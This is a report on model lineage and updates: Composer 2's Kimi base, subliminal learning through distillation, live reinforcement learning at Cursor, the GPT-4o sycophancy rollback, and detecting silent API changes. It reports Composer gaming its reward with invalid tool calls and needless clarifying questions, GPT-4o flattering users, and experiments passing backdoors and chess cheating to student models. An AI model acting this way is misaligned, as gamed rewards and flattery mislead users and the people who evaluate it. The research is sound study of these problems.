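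In a family like Granite's, IBM could publish a corrected base in a day. The owners of the 13 quantised copies could then rerun the compression, which is quick and needs little or no data. The owners of the five fine-tunes would have to find their training data and train again, and the owners of models built on those fine-tunes would have to wait for them to finish. Any of these owners may have lost interest or left the company. If a model's page names no parent, its users have no reason to think the correction applies to them.

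### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI code editor, announced a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means further training of an existing model on large amounts of text. Cursor did not say in the post whose existing model it had used.

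A developer known as Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a program that displayed it, and saw that the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and soon blocked it again.

Moonshot and Cursor then confirmed the connection. Moonshot said in a statement on 20 March (reproduced in Willison, 2026) that Kimi K2.5 provides "the foundation" and that Cursor used it through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving the base model out of the announcement was a mistake.

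Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's full lineage. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, after comparing possible bases on coding knowledge, running costs and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It continued the pretraining on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks and training strengthened what worked. The reinforcement learning updated all the weights, so Composer 2 is a full fine-tune rather than an adapter.

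It also had side effects. The model sometimes began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to use only one of its tools. Cursor noticed these habits because it was watching for new behaviour during training, and it added rewards and penalties to correct them.

Cursor has stated how much of the computation was its own:

| Model | Kimi's share of compute | Cursor's share |
|---|---|---|
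| Composer 2 | About 25% | About 75% |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% |

VentureBeat and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) both attribute the Composer 2 figures to Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president. The Composer 2.5 figures come from Cursor's product page, *Composer*. If Cursor counted the same way both times, it used about three times the base model's compute on Composer 2 and nearly six times on Composer 2.5. Both are far above one-third of the base model's compute, the threshold at which EU guidance can treat a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right.

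Compute is a poor measure of inheritance, though. Every weight that Composer 2 took from Kimi K2.5 started at the value Moonshot had given it. Planting a backdoor takes very little computation, so a base model that accounts for 15% of the compute could still introduce one. Nothing in this episode suggests that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor, but a customer who wanted to check would have needed to know which base model Composer 2 was built on.

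A later post by Willison (2026) quotes a licence clause that Moonshot introduced with Kimi K2. The clause requires any product built on the model to prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. A user on Cursor's forum asked why Composer 2 did not display the name, and VentureBeat thought that Cursor may not have been meeting the requirement at first. Moonshot did not complain, and its commercial partnership may have set different terms, so a breach is possible but unproven.

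Other companies share Cursor's ordinary reasons for using an open base. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, spent so much on AI models that its gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the margin turned positive again after Harvey built a model publicly known to be based on Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot release.

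Cursor's customers learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 only because an internal name was visible for a few hours. Composer is available only through Cursor, so they can't download its weights and compare them with Kimi's. Now that they know the base, they can at least try attacks that work on Kimi K2.5 and follow any reports of flaws in it. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 start from the same Kimi checkpoint. If Moonshot corrected a flaw in that checkpoint, neither model would change until Cursor repeated its own training from the corrected version or repaired the flaw itself.

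## How one model's learning passes to another through its outputs

Cursor could build on Kimi K2.5 because Moonshot had released the weights. A developer who can't get a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities by distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. The student often starts from a base model of its own, so its model page can name the correct base and still leave out the teacher. Tests that infer ancestry by comparing weights can also miss the teacher, because distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights.

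### Learning from probabilities and from text

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. If a developer can see all of the teacher's probabilities, the student can train to match them. A common measure of error for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) × [log *p*(*v*) − log *q*(*v*)]

Here *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, and *q*(*v*) is the student's. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and training averages it over every position in the text. Suppose only three words could complete the sentence "My favourite animal is the".

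| | Cat | Dog | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Student | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.109, −0.086 and 0, so the loss is 0.023. Training pushes the student's score for each word in proportion to the gap between the two rows: up by 0.1 for "cat", down by 0.1 for "dog", and not at all for "owl".

An outsider who buys access to a commercial chatbot usually gets only text. If the teacher writes "cat", the student trains as though "cat" had a probability of 1, which pushes "cat" up by 0.5, "dog" down by 0.4 and "owl" down by 0.1. If the teacher writes "owl" next time, training pushes "owl" up by 0.9. Over many samples, the average push approaches the one that the full probabilities would give. The student can therefore learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs many more examples.

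In a third variant, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token, so someone auditing the saved text would find nothing the teacher wrote. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use this method in the later stages of training.

### A preference hidden in numbers

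In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The basic experiment goes as follows:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction, telling it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
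3. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt.
5. They ask this student about its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student that trained on numbers from the unprompted model.

The student names owls more often than the control does. Cloud and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the numbers with code or written-out reasoning, and when they replaced the favourite animal with harmful behaviour.

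van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with the original code. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, of which 10,000 remained after filtering and sampling. The effect appeared again, and in some new tests it was very large. A student of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control.

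### Why a shared starting model helps

A small model can show how this is possible. Suppose it has two weights, both 1, and two outputs. It predicts the price of a one-kilometre ride from the first weight alone, and it produces a "random number" by adding the two weights. The teacher starts with these weights and trains on prices, which raises its first weight to 1.4. Its "random number" therefore changes from 2 to 2.4, although nobody trained it on random numbers.

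A student that starts with both weights at 1 is trained to produce 2.4. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises both weights to 1.08. This moves its predicted price from €1 to €1.08, towards the teacher's €1.40, without any training on prices. If training continues until its output reaches 2.4, the student predicts €1.20 and has picked up half of the teacher's change.

Suppose another student starts with weights of 2 and 0. It also produces the number 2, and the same step raises its weights to 2.08 and 0.08. Its predicted price moves from €2 to €2.08, away from the teacher's.

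Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the first case. In simplified form, let δ be the teacher's change from the shared starting weights, and let the matrix *J* record how strongly each weight affects the unrelated outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. One step of training on that difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

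δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = η|*J*δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. It doesn't move at all if the teacher's change had no effect on the unrelated outputs.

This argument assumes that both models start from the same weights and that both changes are small. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, point out that the original theory also treats the teacher's training as a single step, whereas real training takes thousands. In their own analysis of many steps, the helpful part of the effect remains, but other terms appear beside it, and the guarantee no longer fully holds. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the effect will be.

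In early experiments, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, which suggested that a shared starting model was essential. Tang and colleagues later found some transfer between different base models, using small models whose training history they knew. They ran thousands of students with different settings and counted how many were more likely than any control student to name the target animal.

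| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model makes transfer far stronger and more reliable, but transfer can happen without one. Some of the larger gains between different models appeared only after training so long that the students became worse at ordinary text. On-policy distillation was more consistent, passing on a preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

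### Where the effect is weak

The effect varies widely between models and traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it strong in Alibaba's Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Political preferences passed more strongly than animal preferences. When the teacher's favourite was the elephant, dog or tiger, the Qwen students named it less often than the control did.

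Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on how the student trains and how researchers question it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using LoRA adapters of different ranks. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, compared with 50.4% for students at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, the effect disappeared for the animals they tested. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model, so calling it a LoRA artifact is too strong.

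The rank-32 student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Nief and colleagues replaced that prompt with one identifying the model as ChatGPT, the wolf rate fell from 50.4% to 19.9%. A developer who tested the student only with the second prompt could miss most of the trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains much of this variation. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The paper found that the owl-style prompt acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. Removing the vector from the teacher prevented nearly all of the transfer. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, the vector didn't change the original model's stated preference, and preferences for those animals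 didn't pass to students either.

### Skills and backdoors

A liking for owls is harmless, and a simple prompt can produce it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of more complicated behaviour. In each test, the teacher and student came from the same base model.

- **A backdoor:** The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on its number sequences did so in 23.5% of such cases, and never for male names.
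- **Cheating:** The teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Students trained on its numbers attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the original model.
- **A skill:** The teacher had learned to count letters in phrases. Training on its answers to unrelated instructions raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from a different base model did not improve.

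The backdoor and cheating students learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. The backdoor also passed through text alone, but the student needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and its French rate peaked at 17%. In another test, the teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function. The answers of a student that saw probabilities accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct answers, while those of a student that saw only text accounted for none.

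These experiments show that traits can pass from one model to another through its outputs, but they don't measure how often this happens. The researchers planted each trait deliberately and trained on narrow data. Dubiński and colleagues don't claim that the effect matters in commercial distillation. Commercial datasets are more varied, but they are also larger and may contain material that openly relates to the trait.

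### What inspection of the data can miss

Filtering out every mention of owls does not remove an owl preference, because no particular number carries the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the number sequences of a teacher model with a panda preference from those of the control. Given one sequence from each, it would pick the right one 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Better classifiers may do better, but a person reading the sequences could not tell them apart.

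Questioning a student after training can also fail to reveal what it picked up from its teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examined how students trained only on numbers represent images internally. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated images had moved closer to the teacher's trait. Students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite animal, but their image representations had shifted about as much as those of students with owl-loving teachers.

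Testing data on the original model may reveal a hidden trait better than reading the data would. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, computed the gradients that the data would produce in the original model, before any student had trained on it. When they had biased the teacher with a steering vector, the average gradient pointed measurably towards that vector. An auditor could use this method to check data for a trait, but would need the model's weights and some idea of which trait to look for.

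A model can acquire a trait without a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, generated lists of numbers with an ordinary random number generator. They estimated which numbers would push a model away from naming elephants and excluded those from training. The model then became more likely to name elephants as its favourite animal. The bias came entirely from what the researchers left out, so a label saying that no AI system had written the data would have been true.

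### The dispute over American models

Distillation has become a diplomatic issue because American companies say Chinese developers copy their models this way. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported such campaigns. According to Lawfare, a legal and security publication, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described one case with 100,000 queries. The White House made a similar accusation in a memo on 23 April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

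On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) followed with a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to hide their identities and get around regional restrictions. The agencies call distillation itself legitimate and useful, but object to the scale of the companies' distillation and to access that breaks American companies' terms of use.

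China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral and common technique that American firms also use, and who threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had already said in July that many American firms distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The spokesperson's reported remarks defended the technique, which both governments accept, but did not address the charge about fraudulent accounts and resellers.

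The American companies could see how many accounts used their systems, what the customers asked and how many tokens they received, but not what the customers did with the answers. Heavy use doesn't prove distillation, and the advisory itself mentions that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software development.

The advisory also describes distillation as the core of these companies' development and says that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list teacher models and skills but don't explain how the agencies linked particular outputs to a finished model, though the agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish.

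At least one entry can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and after the early 2025 date the entry gives for R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong.

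Chinese documents are better evidence that Chinese models were trained on the outputs of American ones. A Reuters investigation, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using these outputs. How much this has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese AI is still disputed. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

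If the claim about Kimi K3 is correct, it also affects companies that build on Kimi. Harvey's legal model would have inherited its weights from Moonshot and, indirectly, some of its behaviour from Anthropic. A model page that listed Kimi K3 as the base would be accurate but would not show the connection to Anthropic.

### Records for generated training data

The experiments suggest what a developer should write down when training on another model's outputs.

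| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The teacher's exact version, system prompt and fine-tuning | In the owl experiment, only the system prompt distinguished the biased teacher from the control |
| The prompts, and the dates of the answers | A company can change the model behind a product name |
| Whether the student saw probabilities or only text | Probabilities can pass on traits with far less data |
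| Filters, and any rule for selecting or excluding examples | Long and Paulo created a preference through exclusions alone |
| The student's own base model | Hidden traits pass most reliably between models with the same base |

A record of how the teacher learned is also useful. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed them.

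With these records, a developer who discovers a flaw in a teacher can find the students trained on its outputs and knows which behaviour to test first. But developers can record only what they know, and one who buys answers through a reseller may not know which model produced them. The US advisory also recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so even when a record names the right teacher, the student may have trained on altered answers.

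Developers have much less to record when they collect AI-written text from the web by accident. Publishers rarely name the model that wrote a page, let alone the version or prompt, and people edit such text and mix it with their own. Developers can save the page's address and the date they collected it. Text from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is unlikely to come from a chatbot, but later text could come from any chatbot.

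Hidden traits probably pass less easily through text on the web. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples from the teacher, and earlier studies that Hadley and Gultepe cite found that paraphrasing or shuffling the data destroyed the signal. A model can still learn another model's style, opinions and mistakes from web text that openly shows them, which makes accusations of distillation harder to settle. A model that writes like Claude may have trained on millions of purchased answers or on pages that Claude's users posted online, and without records of the training data, an outsider may be unable to tell which.

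## How updates reach models already in use

Besides distilling other models, developers train models on their own outputs, with a score attached to each one, and then replace the copies in use with the result. When the scores come from customers, the cycle runs as follows:

1. Copies of the current model answer requests, and the product records how users react.
2. The developer converts those reactions into rewards, numbers that rate each output.
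3. Training adjusts the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.
4. The developer tests the new checkpoint.
5. A small share of users gets the new checkpoint while everyone else keeps the old one. Developers call this comparison an A/B test.
6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one everywhere.

The copies in use get new weights only at the end of the cycle, which can take anything from two hours to several months.

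### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor runs a fast version of this cycle for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *q*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

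0.75*q* − 0.25(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so training favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

To find out how to change the weights, Cursor uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of the average reward = average of [*R* × ∇ log *p*(*a*)]

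Here *p*(*a*) is the probability the model gave to output *a*, *R* is the reward for that output, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. An acceptance raises a suggestion's probability three times as strongly as a rejection lowers it, so the two effects balance when users accept one suggestion in four.

The formula works only if the recorded outputs came from the model now being trained. Suppose the old model showed a suggestion in half of all cases and the updated one shows it in a tenth. The old records then contain that suggestion five times too often. To get fresh records, Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours.

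The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones. For example, if users accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79.

Jackson and colleagues call their approach unusual and write that most other providers release a new model only every few months. GitHub, for example, reports several major updates to its edit-suggestion model since launch, rather than several a day. But other developers can copy the faster method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that A/B tests the new model before general use.

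### Loopholes in the reward

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns them into rewards, and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it is not significantly worse. At full speed, this produces four or five checkpoints a day, so day-old test results may describe a model that Cursor has already replaced several times.

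In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, and the post reporting them gives no margins of error.

Training also strengthened two habits that raised Composer's rewards without improving its work. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

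The other habit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so a response with no edit could not lose points. Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such loopholes more likely but also easier to find. In a simulated test, nobody questions a high score, but people who need working code complain when they don't get it. The researchers write that if the reward accurately measures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That condition is easier to meet for code than for conversation, because code either works or doesn't.

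### Training with slightly old weights

Cursor tries to keep its data fresh by releasing checkpoints quickly. Asynchronous reinforcement learning instead accepts slightly outdated data so that no machine has to wait. SemiAnalysis divides a reinforcement learning system into a generator that writes answers, an environment that scores them, and a trainer that updates the weights and sends them back to the generator. In the asynchronous version, the generator and trainer work at the same time.

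A well-documented early example is INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights from Prime Intellect, the startup that made INTELLECT-1. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained it on mathematics and programming problems rather than on customers' requests. Volunteers' machines around the world, called workers, wrote the answers, while a trusted cluster did the training:

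1. The trainer finishes a new version of the weights and sends it in pieces to relay servers.
2. Each worker downloads the pieces, reassembles them, and computes a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. If it doesn't match the trainer's, the worker discards the file.
3. The worker writes answers to problems chosen by a fixed formula, so that it can't pick easy ones.
4. Validators check the answers and pass the good files to the trainer.
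5. The trainer updates the weights and the cycle repeats.

Sending the 62 gigabytes of weights to all workers took 14 minutes on average. In the run with shorter answers, collecting enough checked answers for a training step took another 22 minutes, and the step itself took about 22 minutes. The trainer would have been idle more than half the time if it had waited for answers from the newest weights, so it used answers from weights at least two versions old. For instance, the update from version 10 to version 11 might use answers that workers wrote with version 8.

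Before the main run, the team tested this delay on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its rewards rose as they did in ordinary training, even when it trained on answers from a version of the model four versions behind. This is good evidence that a short delay does little harm on problems with clear right answers, though the team did not test longer delays.

A separate problem did make training unstable. The method scales each token's update by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability at the start of the step. If the probability of a token in a bad answer rose from 0.001 to 0.1, the ratio was 100, and nothing limited the resulting update. The team capped such ratios at 4, which made training much more stable.

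As in the Covenant run, most participants were strangers, but they sent text instead of weight changes, which made their work easier to check. Each answer came with a compact record of the model's internal activity, and a validator with the right weights could recompute that record up to 100 times faster than the worker had written the answer. A worker that used a different or more heavily rounded model would fail the check and lose its place in the run. However, the relay servers kept only the latest five versions of the weights, so an investigator repeating the check later would need the trainer's archive.

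INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on programming problems, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. The team suspects this score fell because the model was trained only on mathematics and code.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, passed every formal test and still went wrong. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it had released five major updates to the model in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model.

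The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The new model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point from a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.4. With any one change, the flattering answer still loses 0.6 points, but with all three it gains 0.2. The real changes were not all rewards, and OpenAI did not publish their sizes, but the example shows why testing each change separately was not enough.

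OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its scores on standard test sets were generally good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and released the update.

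| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was behaving badly, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not say how many of them had used the faulty version. The release was gradual, but it finished two days before the company recognised the problem. A gradual release limits harm only if it lasts long enough for the harm to appear and someone is measuring something that would reveal it. More users in the A/B test might not have revealed the problem, because people liked being flattered. OpenAI wrote in its first account that it had relied too much on short-term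 feedback.

Cursor's condition failed in this case. The reward measured what users approved of in the moment, which was not always good for them, and few users would have complained about being praised.

Restoring the old version worked because OpenAI still had the earlier checkpoint. But rolling back removes the whole update, so users also lost any improvements in it. To remove only the sycophancy, OpenAI would have had to repeat part of the training or find a way to remove one influence from finished weights.

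OpenAI then changed its release rules so that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. The company added sycophancy tests and planned to have volunteers try some models before release. It had released this update with little explanation because it expected the effects to be minor, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

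### Which version a name refers to

ChatGPT's users could not choose when GPT-4o changed. Businesses that build on a model often want more control, so many providers offer pinned versions, which should stay the same. For example, the name gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 refers to one saved version of GPT-4.1. An alias, by contrast, is a general name that the provider can redirect to newer versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in 19 months.

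All of the nine model providers examined used model names with a date or version number, but only five documented names that stay fixed to one version, and only two published a list of which version each alias currently refers to. Seven of the nine also ran a chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed the exact model version it used.

A request that names a specific model version may still be answered by a different one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with the newer gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's responses would not have known.

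Facchini also tested whether a pinned model stays the same. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini asked gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to decide how much to invest in a fictional startup. Both rounds used the same set of prompts, which differed from one another only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. The model gave more money to founders from elite universities in both years, but the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. An apparent advantage for founders with French names disappeared.

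Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence supports only a change in the overall pattern. The cause is unknown. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output. Facchini's 2025 records also include only the model name requested in the code, not the name of the model that responded.

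Providers eventually withdraw pinned versions too. Facchini tested four models in 2025. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service the study used. OpenAI plans to shut down the fourth, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in January 2027.

Customers mostly have to trust the provider about which version they are getting. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety tests. They argue that this is a choice rather than a technical necessity, because the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a code computed from its contents. Anyone who notes the code during a test can later request exactly the same version.

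### How outsiders detect a change

Without such a code, an outsider can compare the model's answers over time. But a model's answers vary even when nobody has changed it, so the outsider has to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for providers that return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The test sends the single letter "x" several times and averages these numbers for each token. Suppose two tokens average −0.5 and −1.2 in one period, and −0.7 and −1.1 in the next. The differences are 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is their average, 0.15. To find out whether 0.15 is unusual, the test repeatedly pools the samples, divides them at random into two groups, and recomputes the score. If only 1 in 1,000 random divisions gives a score of at least 0.15, chance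 is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the periods.

The researchers tried the test on models they had deliberately altered. It gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and could detect some changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the model services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a site that gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities the test needs.

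Another test needs only the text a model returns. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. When a model is set to choose its most likely token, such a prompt might produce "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always answers "cat".

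The simplest version of the test reports a change if a token appears in one set of samples but not in the other. With *k* evenly tied tokens, *n* samples from the original model and *m* new ones, the error rates are

false alarms ≤ *k*(1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)ᵐ

missed changes ≤ *k*⁻ⁿ

The limit on missed changes applies if the altered model always gives one of the tied tokens. With two tied tokens and 50 original samples, it is almost zero. False alarms are the bigger problem. Even if nothing has changed, three new samples will all be the same a quarter of the time, but ten will all be the same only about 0.2% of the time. Using several prompts also reduces false alarms. With three new samples per prompt, the chance that five independent prompts all look changed by accident is about 0.1%.

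With five prompts and three samples per prompt, the fuller version of the test scored a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The next-best test that used only text reached 61% at the same cost.

Repeated checks also cause false alarms to accumulate. An auditor who checks every hour with a false-alarm rate of 1% will get about 88 false alarms a year from a model that never changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as one continuous test, which raises an alarm the first time a running measure of evidence passes a threshold. The auditor sets this threshold to limit false alarms over the whole process. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this with e-values, a kind of running score that is not expected to grow if nothing has changed.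 If the score starts at 1, the chance that it will ever reach 100 without a real change is at most 1%, no matter how often the auditor checks.

In real use, both of Chauvin's tests found many apparent changes but could confirm few of them:

| | Probability test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| Services monitored | 189 | 53 |
| Period | Over 4 months in 2025 | 23 days |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |
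| Directly confirmed by a provider | 0 | 1 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. None affected the 19 OpenAI services in the sample. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. In the one confirmed change, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

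Neither test identifies what changed, because new weights, a new system prompt and different chips can all affect the first token. An alarm is therefore a reason to run more thorough tests rather than evidence of new training. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep its answers to them constant, although this might create inconsistencies elsewhere.

### Changes outside the weights

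A company can change the behaviour of every copy of a model without training it. Suppose the company adds an instruction telling the taxi model to increase every price by €2. All customers see higher prices immediately, although the weight in the model's file is still 1.6. Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance rules mostly concern the model itself, while many changes that users notice happen in the system around it.

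| What changes | Example | New weights? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Modified instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X in three incidents in 2025 | No |
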